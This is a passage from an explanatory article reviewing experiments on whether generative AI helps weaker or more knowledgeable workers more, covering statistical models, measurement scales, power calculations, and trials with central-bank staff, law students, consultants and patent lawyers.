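| *c*·*K*ᵢ | How much domain knowledge helps when working alone |
| *d*·*S*ᵢ | How much better people with more AI-tool skill do when working alone |
| *e*·(AI × *K*ᵢ) | How much the gain from AI changes with domain knowledge |
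| *f*·(AI × *S*ᵢ) | How much the gain from AI changes with AI-tool skill |
| *u*ᵢ | The analyst's personal baseline: how far their solo accuracy is from what the two tests predict |
| *v*ᵢ·AI | The analyst's personal AI effect: how far their gain is from what the two tests predict |
| *q*ⱼ | How difficult the question is |

The two interaction terms, *e* and *f*, show whether knowledge and skill explain who gains more. A positive *e* means that people who know the subject gain more from AI, as the amplifying view predicts, and a negative *e* means that newcomers gain more. The term *f* has the same interpretation for tool skill. If both are near zero but *v* varies widely, analysts gain different amounts for reasons that neither test measures.

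Researchers can easily mistake the other terms for an answer. With AI, the advantage of knowing more about the subject is *c* + *e*. When both use AI, an expert may therefore outscore a novice even if *e* is zero, much as Ines outscored Tom. The coefficient *d* is a useful check, since skill with a chatbot shouldn't help anyone who isn't using one. If *d* is large, the skill test is probably measuring general ability too.

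Analysts have to be tested before the experiment, so that using the AI can't change their scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring both traits before random assignment, and testing interactions directly instead of testing each subgroup separately. With separate tests, gains of the same size can easily be significant among experts but not among novices if there are fewer novices.

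The model still assumes that AI makes every question easier by the same amount, which is unlikely. On the bank task, AI seemed to help most with easy questions. Strong analysts can already answer easy questions, so a tool that helps only with those will benefit weaker analysts more. The tool then appears to work better for weak analysts, even though the difference comes from which questions it helps with. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) describes the same problem with questionnaires in drug trials, where a drug that relieves some symptoms more than others can create a false link between its effect and how ill patients were at the start.

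The remedy is to estimate each question's difficulty twice, once with AI and once without, as Riedl and Weidmann's model does.

### Who gains more can depend on the scale

The model's log-odds conveniently keep every predicted probability between 0 and 1, but they can also change who appears to gain more. Suppose Tom, the invented analyst who went from 50% to 80% correct, has a colleague who went from 90% to 98%. Tom gained 30 percentage points and the colleague 8. But the colleague gained more on the log-odds scale, because the colleague's odds of a correct answer rose from 9 to 49, a factor of more than 5, while Tom's rose from 1 to 4, a factor of 4.

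Conversely, AI can help everyone equally in log-odds but unequally in points. An increase of 0.8 in log-odds takes an analyst from 50% to 69%, from 80% to 90%, and from 95% to about 98%. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) attributes this pattern to the room left for improvement, which is greatest when the outcome is most uncertain. With data like these, a researcher can correctly find that weaker analysts gain more in points and that all analysts gain the same in log-odds.

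The same is true of time. Tom saved more minutes, but Ines saved a larger share of her time, so she gains more on a log scale, which turns equal ratios into equal differences. According to *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2022), an effect on a positive outcome such as time can be the same for everyone on the original scale, here minutes, and vary on the log scale, or the reverse. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4 saved law students roughly the same amount of time whatever their usual speed. Saving an hour, for example, halves a two-hour task but takes only a quarter off a four-hour one, so the fast students gained more in relative terms.

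Points suit an employer who wants fewer wrong answers. Log-odds and log time are better for testing whether the tool works differently for different people, because they correct for some of the difference in where people start. But log-odds are unreliable near a perfect score. An analyst who goes from 45 to 49 right out of 50 has multiplied the odds of a right answer by more than 5, and one more right answer would make the odds infinite. It is safest to choose the main scale before seeing the results and then report both.

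Some differences between analysts hold whichever scale is used to measure accuracy. For example, analyst B became more accurate with the chatbot and analyst C became less accurate. But C's loss was small enough to be due to chance, so even this comparison needs more data.

### More questions or more people?

Suppose a researcher gives each analyst 40 questions to answer alone and 40 to answer with AI, and accuracy is near 60% in both conditions. By luck alone, each score has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/40), or 7.7 points. The gain is the difference between the two scores, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large, about 11 points.

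Suppose also that true gains vary from one analyst to another with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then the noise is slightly larger than the real variation the researcher wants to explain. The reliability of the measured gains, meaning the share of their variance that is real, is

10² / (10² + 11²) ≈ 0.45.

Noise in the gains weakens their correlation with anything else. If the true correlation between tool skill and gain is 0.3, the researcher can expect to see 0.3 × √0.45, or about 0.2. The number of analysts needed to detect a correlation *r*, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

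*n* = 3 + (2.8 / artanh *r*)²,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which for small correlations is close to *r* itself. This gives 85 analysts for a correlation of 0.3 and about 190 for 0.2. Even that assumes a perfect measure of skill. If the skill test has a reliability of 0.7, the number rises to about 270.

The same calculation shows what happens with more or fewer questions.

| Questions per condition | Margin of error for one analyst's gain | Reliability of gains | Correlation the researcher sees | Analysts needed | Answers to collect |
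|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±43 points | 0.17 | 0.12 | 505 | 10,100 |
| 20 | ±30 points | 0.29 | 0.16 | 295 | 11,800 |
| 40 | ±21 points | 0.45 | 0.20 | 190 | 15,200 |
| 160 | ±11 points | 0.77 | 0.26 | 110 | 35,200 |

Asking more questions measures each analyst's gain more precisely, but the study still needs at least 85 analysts. Even if gains were measured perfectly, the correlation to detect would be only 0.3, and a correlation of that size can appear by chance among a few dozen people. If analysts are easy to recruit, it is more efficient to ask many people a few questions each, since the design with 10 questions per condition needs the fewest answers overall.

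*Power contours* (2019) explains that researchers in psychology and neuroscience can often use fewer participants if they run more trials per person, as long as single measurements are very noisy. Once the noise is small compared with the differences between people, extra trials add little. In an example from insulin sensitivity research in *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (2024), going from two pairs of measurements per person to five cut the standard error of one person's treatment effect from 25 units to 16, but barely reduced the number of people needed.

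*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that testing an interaction, such as whether skilled analysts gain more than unskilled ones, takes about four times the sample needed to test an average effect. If half the analysts are skilled and half are not, each half's average gain has twice the variance of the overall average, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a 10-point difference in gain between the halves therefore takes four times as many analysts as detecting an average gain of 10 points. Kamali and colleagues had only about ten people in each experience group, and rightly called those comparisons exploratory.

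Riedl and Weidmann's study had many participants and few questions per person, the opposite of the bank task. Each of the 667 participants answered three questions alone and nine with AI, so the researchers chose not to draw conclusions about individuals. They could still estimate how ability and gain are related across people.

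## Do weaker performers gain more?

Of the three bank analysts, the one who did worst alone gained the most accuracy from the chatbot, and the one who did best alone had no measurable gain. Larger studies had already found the same pattern. In a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, 444 professionals did short writing jobs, such as press releases and emails. Choi and colleagues note in their review that people who wrote poorly on a first task without AI improved most when they had ChatGPT for the second, while strong writers only got faster. The same year, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond reported on customer-support agents whose company had introduced an AI assistant. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the later version of that study, in which novices and less skilled agents resolved 30% to 34% more issues per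 hour, while the most experienced agents hardly changed. In an experiment with management consultants, the bottom half of performers also gained more than the top half.

Because of these results, people usually expect generative AI to help weaker performers most in office work. But the results come from studies of writing emails and answering customers, whereas analysts mostly find and interpret facts in long documents.

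### Staff at the Central Bank of Ireland

Ireland's central bank, which also regulates financial firms, tried AI on work much closer to the bank task. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial completed by 143 staff, about 7% of the central bank's workforce. The volunteers chose between two tasks, and 76 worked on documents and 67 on data.

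On the documents task, everyone first had 30 minutes to answer four questions without AI about an Irish insurer's solvency report, which covers the company's business, risks and capital in about 100 pages. The researchers then gave a chatbot to about half of them, chosen at random, and everyone had up to 60 minutes to answer 12 questions about another insurer's report. The chatbot was a RAG system running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The control group had only a PDF of the report. Two graders marked each answer from 0 to 4 without knowing who had used AI.

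The AI group averaged 2.21 for quality, 17% higher than the control group's 1.89, and took 33 minutes compared with 50. Adjusting for participants' backgrounds and first scores reduces the quality difference from 0.32 points to 0.23. Participants timed themselves and nobody enforced the time limit, so the times are approximate, but careless timing is unlikely to explain a 17-minute difference.

Some of the quality gain comes from questions worded so that they could be answered with a yes or no. One asked whether the report clearly identified the roles and responsibilities of the board and its committees. A quarter of the control group's answers were just "yes" or "no", which earned 0 or 1 out of 4, compared with fewer than 5% of the AI group's. The chatbot generally wrote a fuller answer. The AI group averaged 2.56 on this question and the control group 1.14, which accounts for 0.12 of the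 0.32-point difference across the whole test. A second question had the same flaw. On both, the chatbot may have helped as much by writing more than one word as by adding any understanding of insurers.

The researchers also split people by their score on the first test.

| | First test, everyone alone | Second test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half, with AI | 1.38 | 2.12 | +0.74 |
| Top half, with AI | 2.67 | 2.28 | −0.39 |
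| Top half, without AI | 2.72 | 2.05 | −0.67 |

Strong staff scored lower on the second test, but those with the chatbot fell less and finished 0.23 points ahead of those without it, who fell from 2.72 to 2.05. Looking only at the AI group's scores would make the chatbot seem to help weak staff and hurt strong ones. The second test was longer and slightly harder. Some of the fall is also regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for an extreme first score to score nearer the average the next time.

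That tendency would also have raised the scores of weak staff without any AI, so the 0.74-point rise overstates how much the chatbot helped them. The other numbers allow a rough but fairer estimate. The whole control group averaged 1.89 and its stronger members 2.05. If about half of the group were weaker members, they must have averaged about 1.73. On that estimate, the chatbot raised scores by about 0.39 points for weak staff and 0.23 for strong staff. With about 19 people in each of the four groups, the 0.16-point difference between those gains has a margin of error of roughly 0.45 points either way.

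So the Irish result fits levelling but can't establish it. The first test also didn't reliably identify the weaker performers. After the researchers controlled for background and AI access, people who scored one point higher on the first test scored, on average, only 0.14 points higher on the second.

AI did not speed up the bottom half of performers more than the top half. With AI, the bottom half went from using 70% of the time limit to 49%, and the top half went from 85% to 59%, a relative reduction of about 30% for each.

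The AI group did well when the answer was in one section of the report, as with the question about the board, but badly when people had to collect facts from throughout the document. When asked to describe the insurer's business model succinctly, the control group averaged 1.93 and the AI group 1.10. Results on the bank task suggested that its RAG system had the same weakness.

On the data task, however, the AI group did worse than the control group. Staff had to retrieve 40 values, such as premiums by line of business, from an insurer's regulatory returns. The control group used an Excel file with pivot tables, and the AI group used a GPT-4o tool that turned plain-English questions into database queries. The AI group got 32.3 of the 40 values right, 12% fewer than the control group's 36.5, and both groups took about 33 minutes.

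Participants had chosen their own task, and the data task attracted people who worked with data for a living. On its first test, 49 of the 67 scored 100%, and this ceiling effect kept the researchers from separating strong performers from weak ones. In the AI group, scores fell from 100% to 84% among people with a perfect first score and from 80% to 66% among the rest. Most of these people could already do the job with a familiar tool, so they had little to gain from a new one that sometimes returned the wrong figures.

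Among people who used the AI tool, those with more experience of generative AI scored higher on the data task. This is weak evidence that experience helps, because only about 30 people used the tool and the researchers did not assign experience at random. Experience might help people avoid some of the mistakes the researchers found. Some people left the word "ratio" out of a question about the insurer's capital ratio and got the wrong answer. Others requested premiums for one line of business at a time, when a single question would have returned all twelve.

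### Four trials with law students

Law schools have tested the levelling claim more often than central banks have. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, worked on all four trials below, which used models ranging from GPT-4 in 2023 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The earliest study is *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2025). According to Legal Cheek's *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI*, 48 students took one exam without AI and then, after training in prompting, a second with GPT-4. Low performers improved by 45%, while top students dropped by 20%. Choi and colleagues later described the effect on top students as nil or slightly negative. Everyone used GPT-4 on the second exam, so regression to the mean would have produced some of this pattern even if GPT-4 had no effect.

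The drafting trial by Choi and colleagues had a better design because each of its 59 students worked both with and without GPT-4. The students first took about two hours of training on using GPT-4 for legal work. Their work was graded on a 4.0 scale.

| | Grade without AI | Grade with GPT-4 | Time saved | Slope without AI | Slope with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
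| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 24% | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Employee handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | 21% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 12% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

GPT-4 saved time on every task but clearly raised grades only on the contract. The slopes show how much higher a student could expect to score on one task if their grade on another task, done without AI, was a full point higher. On the contract, this advantage fell from 0.56 points without AI to 0.19 with GPT-4, and it fell by even more on the complaint. On the two tasks where GPT-4 barely changed the average grade, it barely changed the slope either. Choi and colleagues concluded that where AI improves quality, it helps the weakest performers most.

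Their comparison has a flaw, however. For students who used GPT-4 on the contract, it compares contract grades with grades on the handbook section and the memo, which those students wrote without AI. For students who drafted the contract without AI, it compares contract grades with grades on the complaint, which they also drafted without AI. Contracts and complaints may draw on similar skills. Grades on the handbook and the memo hardly predicted each other even without AI, so they would probably have predicted contract grades poorly whether or not GPT-4 had a levelling effect.

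The spread of grades is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a baseline. GPT-4 cut the standard deviation of contract grades from 0.56 to 0.40 and of complaint grades from 0.59 to 0.50 while raising the average, so weak drafts probably did improve more than strong ones. The spread of completion times did not narrow in the same way, since slow students saved about as much time as fast ones.

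Schwarcz and colleagues ran the next trial in October and November 2024, with 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan. It compared Vincent AI, a legal RAG tool, with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model that plans before responding. According to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), three groups of students started at different points in a cycle of no AI, Vincent and o1-preview. Law professors scored the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

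LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that the quality of students' work rose on four of six tasks, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. Students also finished five of the tasks faster, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent. Most of the improvement in quality was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 invented facts or sources, against 3 with Vincent.

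The headline figure was productivity, which the researchers defined as quality divided by minutes. It rose by as much as 140% in the working paper and by 50% to 130% in the version Schwarcz and colleagues published in 2026. The higher figures are hard to reconcile with the separate results for quality and time. If quality rose by at most 28% and time fell by at most 28%, the ratio of the group averages could have risen by at most 78%. The researchers probably averaged each student's own ratio, which gives a lot of weight to anyone who finished very quickly. A few students who rushed with AI could therefore account for much of the gain.

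This trial provides less evidence than its size would suggest on whether weaker performers gain more. LawSites mentions that the full study also analyses students by skill level, but the headline results are averages for each tool and task. The registered plan lists gender and university as possible subgroups, not baseline skill. The trial shows that the average gain in quality was larger with the tools of late 2024 than with GPT-4 in 2023.

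In the fourth trial, which Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz reported in April 2026, students who had used AI to prepare did better work afterward without it. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the design. About 100 second- and third-year students worked on an obscure subject, servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that bind later owners of an object. They had 75 minutes to write a memo on the rule from five sources, ten minutes for a closed-book quiz, an hour to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's case, and 20 minutes to revise the second memo. One group used Gemini for the first memo, and both groups used it for the revision.

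Minnesota Law reports that the first memos were 50% to 70% better with Gemini. In the revision, however, weak drafts often improved while strong ones sometimes got worse. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz suggests that fatigue and time pressure may have contributed, since the revision came last and was short.

Both groups revised with AI, so we can't tell how the same drafts would have fared if students had revised them alone. In Ireland, comparison with a control group showed that an apparent loss among strong staff was a small gain. The same may be true of the Minnesota revision. A tired student with 20 minutes left could easily make a good memo worse without using Gemini, and a memo that got a high grade partly by luck would tend to score lower the second time anyway.

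### Education and the task without AI

The experiment by Cruces and colleagues avoids this difficulty by grouping people by education, which doesn't change between tests, instead of by a first score, which can be low because someone had a bad day.

The 1,174 participants were Argentines aged 25 to 45. 520 had finished high school and completed less than half of a further degree, and 654 had gone further. Each received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, with a short report attached, and had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. Half had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. A language model graded the replies, and its grades closely matched those of two students who marked a tenth of them by hand.

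The scores below are in standard deviations, measured from the average of the less educated group without AI.

| | Less education | More education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task, with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Follow-up, after working without AI | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Follow-up, after working with AI | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

AI closed three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated participants on the task. The more educated had slightly less room to improve, but this ceiling effect explains only a small part of the narrowing, since only 21% of them and 13% of the less educated reached the top of the scale with AI. About 13% of the control group probably used outside AI against the rules, which would make the measured gains smaller than the true gains.

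The chat logs show how people closed the gap. Of those who used the assistant, 64% pasted its text whole into their final answer, and less educated people were about 10 percentage points more likely to do so. More educated people more often opened with a specific request and mixed the assistant's text with their own. If most people submit roughly what the assistant wrote, their scores will be close together whatever they could have done alone. Peh and colleagues call this the "AI floor." By their formula, an assistant that succeeds three times out of four by itself would narrow the gap between any two people by three-quarters.

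The follow-up results fit that reading. Once participants no longer had the assistant, a gap of 0.200 between the two education groups reappeared. Earlier AI use had helped the less educated group a little and harmed neither group, but the experiment could not confirm that the gap was smaller than among people who had never had the assistant.

Among people who relied heavily on the assistant, those who took longer than the median also retained more. They scored 0.73 on the follow-up, while the quicker ones scored 0.07, although the two groups' original answers had been about equally good. People chose how long to spend, so the slower ones may just have been more conscientious.

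As in Ireland and Minnesota, AI narrowed the gap in quality but not in speed. The less educated participants saved about one minute out of nearly eleven and the more educated saved one and a half, a difference that could be due to chance. The three bank analysts are the exception, since the slowest saved the most time, but one very quick analyst and one slow one are enough to produce that pattern.

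### What has qualified the 2023 findings

Cruces and colleagues also list results that contradict the early studies. Daniotti and colleagues studied more than 160,000 software developers and found productivity gains concentrated among experienced developers. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser, which made no significant difference to revenue or profit on average. Those who had been doing well gained, while those who had been doing badly lost. Roldan found larger gains for stronger participants in a university debating competition.

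These cases probably differ from the 2023 experiments in how much work remained after the AI had answered. When a chatbot writes a competent press release, little work remains, but an owner who gets business advice still has to work out which suggestions suit the shop and then carry them out. A struggling owner may be worse at both. The Irish trial showed a similar contrast on a smaller scale. The chatbot's answer about the board was good enough to hand in, and its users scored far above the control group. Its answer about the business model was often incomplete, and users who didn't notice scored below people with a PDF.

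Levelling therefore depends on the task and the tool. The evidence for it is good where the AI's own answer is better than what a weaker person would have written and needs little judgement to use. This was true of the contract in Choi and colleagues' trial and of the Argentine email. It was not true of the client memo, where GPT-4 did not help weaker students catch up, or of the Irish data task, where it made good analysts less accurate.

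### Low solo performance is not low domain knowledge

These trials don't support giving AI to people on the grounds that they are new to a subject. The trials mostly sort people by how well they perform alone, and someone can do badly alone for reasons that have little to do with how well they know the subject.

Suppose an Irish participant who has supervised insurers for ten years is asked whether the report identifies the board's responsibilities, and answers "yes". The answer is correct, but the graders give it 1 out of 4. A new recruit who knows nothing about insurance but reads quickly and writes in full paragraphs gets a 3. The supervisor is in the bottom half despite knowing more about the subject than the recruit, and the chatbot will raise the supervisor's score a good deal by writing the paragraph. The bank analysts provide a real but tiny example, in which A and B tied on the subject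 quiz but A did much better alone.

Several of the trials also removed most of the advantage of knowing the subject. Fitzpatrick and colleagues assumed no background in insurance and handed out sheets of terms and definitions. Choi and colleagues supplied the legal elements for the complaint, the terms for the contract and the cases for the memo, so only the handbook section required research. The 2026 law trial used a subject its students were unlikely to have encountered. Cruces and colleagues wrote a task that required no industry knowledge, so the gap they measured reflects general education, such as practice in reading reports and organising an argument.

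Subject knowledge matters less when analysts are given definitions. In ordinary work they don't get a sheet of definitions, so a newcomer may not notice when the chatbot confuses office emissions with financed emissions. AI might therefore increase specialists' advantage over newcomers even in an office where it narrows differences in general reading and writing. Fitzpatrick and colleagues recorded each person's role and years at the bank but used these only to adjust the average effect of AI, so their trial doesn't show whether specialists gained more or less than newcomers.

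## When does subject knowledge make AI more useful?

Four other experiments come closer to testing subject knowledge than the trials in Ireland, Minnesota and Argentina. One compared three occupations doing the same job, one studied consultants attempting data science, one studied consultants working on a case that GPT-4 got wrong, and one compared patent lawyers with different amounts of experience. None directly tested what people knew beforehand, so we have to use occupation, coding experience or years in the job as a proxy.

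### Doing a colleague's job with AI

Web analysts at IG Group, a British financial firm that trades derivatives, write articles about investing for its website. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether AI would let other employees do this job as well as the analysts. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*). The marketers worked in the same department as the analysts and knew roughly what the job involved, but had never written such articles. The technologists had no background in marketing or writing.

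Participants first planned an article, which included background research and an outline, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use a custom AI tool, and IG executives graded the results from 1 to 5.

AI cut average planning time from 63 minutes to 23 and average writing time from 87 minutes to 22. The whole article took about 45 minutes instead of two and a half hours.

The scores, mostly from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), depended much more on the person's job.

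| | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Gain in planning | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | +0.30 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | +1.14 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | +1.03 | 3.42 |

In planning, AI closed the gap for everyone. Technologists with AI even scored higher than web analysts without it. In writing, the marketers with AI came within 0.04 points of the analysts, but the technologists stayed half a point behind. Technologists who wrote without AI averaged 3.38, so the tool improved their articles by almost nothing. (Harvard Business Review lists the technologists' two writing scores in the opposite order, but Rand confirms that 3.42 is the score with AI. Either way, the gain is close to zero.)

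The researchers interviewed participants to find out why. To plan an article, people mainly had to judge whether a topic and outline were good enough, and outlines follow a template that the technologists found familiar. Writing the article required many small decisions about which of the AI's sentences to keep, change or drop. The marketers knew how the company's articles should sound and could edit the AI's draft to match, but many technologists pasted it in unchanged.

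Vendraminelli and colleagues attribute the difference to "knowledge distance", meaning how far a person's existing knowledge is from the knowledge a task requires. Rand compares it to music, where someone who plays one woodwind instrument can pick up another fairly easily but would find a string instrument much harder. The "GenAI wall" is the point beyond which AI does little to close the gap between outsiders and the people who normally do the task. Its position depends on the task as well as the distance, since the same technologists hit it in writing but not in planning.

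On the bank task, an insurance supervisor would probably be a near outsider. The supervisor may never have seen the term "financed emissions", but knows that regulatory terms have exact definitions and that a figure for one division is not the figure for the company. A software developer with the same chatbot might not think to check how the term is defined or whether a figure covers the whole company.

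The experiment has some weaknesses. If the researchers split the 12 web analysts evenly, only about six worked with AI and six without, so the analysts' gain of 0.30 could easily be due to chance. The researchers also couldn't assign people to occupations at random, and technologists may differ from marketers in how much they write or how much they care about an article for the website. The experiment also tests craft more than subject knowledge. Developers at a derivatives firm may well know as much about investing as its marketing staff do, but they lacked a sense of what makes a good article, which is only part of the domain knowledge that matters when extracting facts from documents.

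### Consultants doing data science

IG's technologists gained nothing from AI on the harder half of an unfamiliar job, but consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did much better with it on data-science problems. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report this spring 2024 experiment in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*. Of the 573 consultants who started, 487 handed in work for both of their assigned tasks. One group had ChatGPT running GPT-4 and up to 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The control group received equally long training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

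Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

- **Coding:** write a program in Python to clean and combine two datasets, then find the top five customers.
- **Statistics:** find mistakes in an AI-written analysis plan, interpret graphs and work out probabilities.
- **Prediction:** use past football results to build a model of how predictable each match was.

The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would be a useful guide but would fail if left to answer alone. As a benchmark, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the same kind of work without AI. The table shows how many percentage points the consultants' average scores fell below the data scientists'.

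| | Gap without AI | Gap with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 17 |

ChatGPT also saved about 9 of 78 minutes on coding and 14 of 68 on prediction, but no time on statistics.

The 14-point gap in coding is small enough that chance could explain it, and an earlier version of the paper described the consultants as level with the data scientists on that task. The current version, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, concludes that the consultants fell short. The comparison also favors the consultants, because the data scientists had no AI. In a real office the data scientists would have ChatGPT too, and the experiment doesn't show how much they would gain from it.

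Some of the consultants could already code, so Wiles and colleagues could compare people with different amounts of relevant knowledge. The gains and gaps below are derived from their regression, again in percentage points.

| | Gain, never coded | Gain, competent coders | Gap with AI, never coded | Gap with AI, competent coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 55 | 51 | 16 | 5 |
| Statistics | 31 | 16 | 13 | 5 |
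| Prediction | 9 | 27 | 34 | 20 |

With AI, competent coders came closer to the data scientists on all three tasks. But they gained only about as much as non-coders on coding and half as much on statistics, and the statistics difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Competent coders had a smaller gap to close on statistics, since they were only 21 points behind the data scientists without AI.

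The prediction task may be an exception. Competent coders gained three times as much on it as people who had never coded. It was the most open-ended of the three tasks, because participants had to choose their own method and decide what "predictable" should mean. Subject knowledge could therefore plausibly have made ChatGPT's suggestions more useful. But the evidence is thin, because the 18-point difference between the two gains has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. A degree in a quantitative subject made no clear difference to the gain on any task.

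The consultants' new abilities did not measurably last once they lost access to ChatGPT. After the tasks, both groups answered five technical questions without AI, and the ChatGPT group scored between 7.5 points lower and 5 points higher than the other group, with no consistent pattern. Wiles and colleagues therefore compare AI to an exoskeleton, which strengthens the body only while it is worn. However, three hours of timed work is little time to learn data science, so the result can't show what longer use would do.

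The ChatGPT group ended up with a less accurate idea of the tool's limits than the control group. When asked how likely GPT-4 was to solve four problems it usually got wrong, they gave estimates 5 to 10 points higher.

### Work within AI's reach and work beyond it

A data scientist might have spotted those limits. But people who know their field can also trust AI too much, as Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. In 2023, they gave 758 BCG consultants two kinds of work typical of the job. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what AI can do. Two tasks can look equally hard to a person even though AI can do only one of them.

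About half of the consultants worked through 18 assignments on developing a new shoe for a neglected market, such as proposing ideas, dividing customers into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do useful work of this kind from simple prompts. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10.

The remaining consultants advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most room to grow. The correct answer depended on details in the accompanying interviews, although the spreadsheet they received seemed to contain everything necessary. GPT-4 tended to give the wrong brand even when the prompt included all the material. BCG used similar cases to interview job candidates, so the consultants were familiar with this kind of problem.

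For both kinds of work, the researchers randomly assigned people to no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to prompt it well.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New shoe** | | | |
| Quality, 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Assignments completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last assignment | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
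| Minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the argument, 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe assignments, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work in less time. On the brand case, they worked faster but were 13 to 24 percentage points less likely to be right. In the control group, 84% solved the case, so most consultants knew enough to solve it. Many of those with GPT-4 must therefore have missed a correct answer they could have reached alone.

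The overview slightly improved people's work on the shoe task and seems to have worsened their work on the brand case, although the 11-point difference between the two AI groups on the case is only borderline significant. People who saw the overview also spent five minutes less on the case than those who had only GPT-4, so the overview may have encouraged them to trust GPT-4.

GPT-4 also made wrong answers more convincing. Graders who didn't know which brand was right rated each argument for clarity and persuasiveness. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.5 points higher than those without it. A manager who doesn't know the subject would find these mistakes harder to see.

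As in other early studies, the consultants who had done worse on a first task without AI seemed to gain most from GPT-4 on the shoe assignments. *Who the Agent Rewards* reports improvements of 43% for those below average and 17% for those above it. This is weak evidence that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger consultants, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared the two halves of the AI users across the two tasks without a control group. Across all three groups, each extra point on the first task predicted only 0.17 more points on the second, so regression to the mean would have narrowed the gap considerably even without AI. The Irish central bank's first test had the same problem.

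Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were 12 percentage points less likely than the others to solve the brand case, which was beyond GPT-4's abilities, but they did just as well on the shoe assignments. This comparison pools people with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 did newcomers more harm.

The size of the loss on the brand case shouldn't be generalised, because it comes from a single case that the researchers revised until GPT-4 struggled with it. The model dates from spring 2023, and newer ones may well handle the case, but users still have to notice when a task is beyond the abilities of the model they use.

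### Three months of patent drafting

These experiments took a few hours each, too short to show whether AI changes what people know. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US law firms for three months. A patent's claims define what it protects, and an unnecessary "must" or "essential" can narrow that protection. Lawyers need years of supervised practice to write claims well.

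Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, describes the design in detail in Korean. The researchers gave 90 randomly chosen lawyers InFlow, a writing assistant Google was developing, and the other 43 kept their usual tools. After about ten days, and again after about 90, both groups drafted part of a patent application for a fictional invention, and only the first group could use the assistant. At 90 days, everyone also corrected, without AI, a draft full of errors. Two lawyers from a separate firm graded each piece without knowing who had used AI.

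The AI group's drafts were 0.34 standard deviations better after ten days and 0.38 better after 90. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more from the assistant than senior lawyers.

On the correction task, however, senior lawyers who had spent three months with the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than senior lawyers who had not, while juniors showed no average improvement. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by two members of the team, reports that the juniors had more strong results and more weak ones.

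The drafting result is an average gain from using the tool, while the correction result is a change in solo performance. More experienced lawyers gained less while using the tool, but they may have learned more from months of using it. If so, a later trial could underestimate how much senior lawyers had benefited, because their solo scores would already have risen, shrinking the measured gain.

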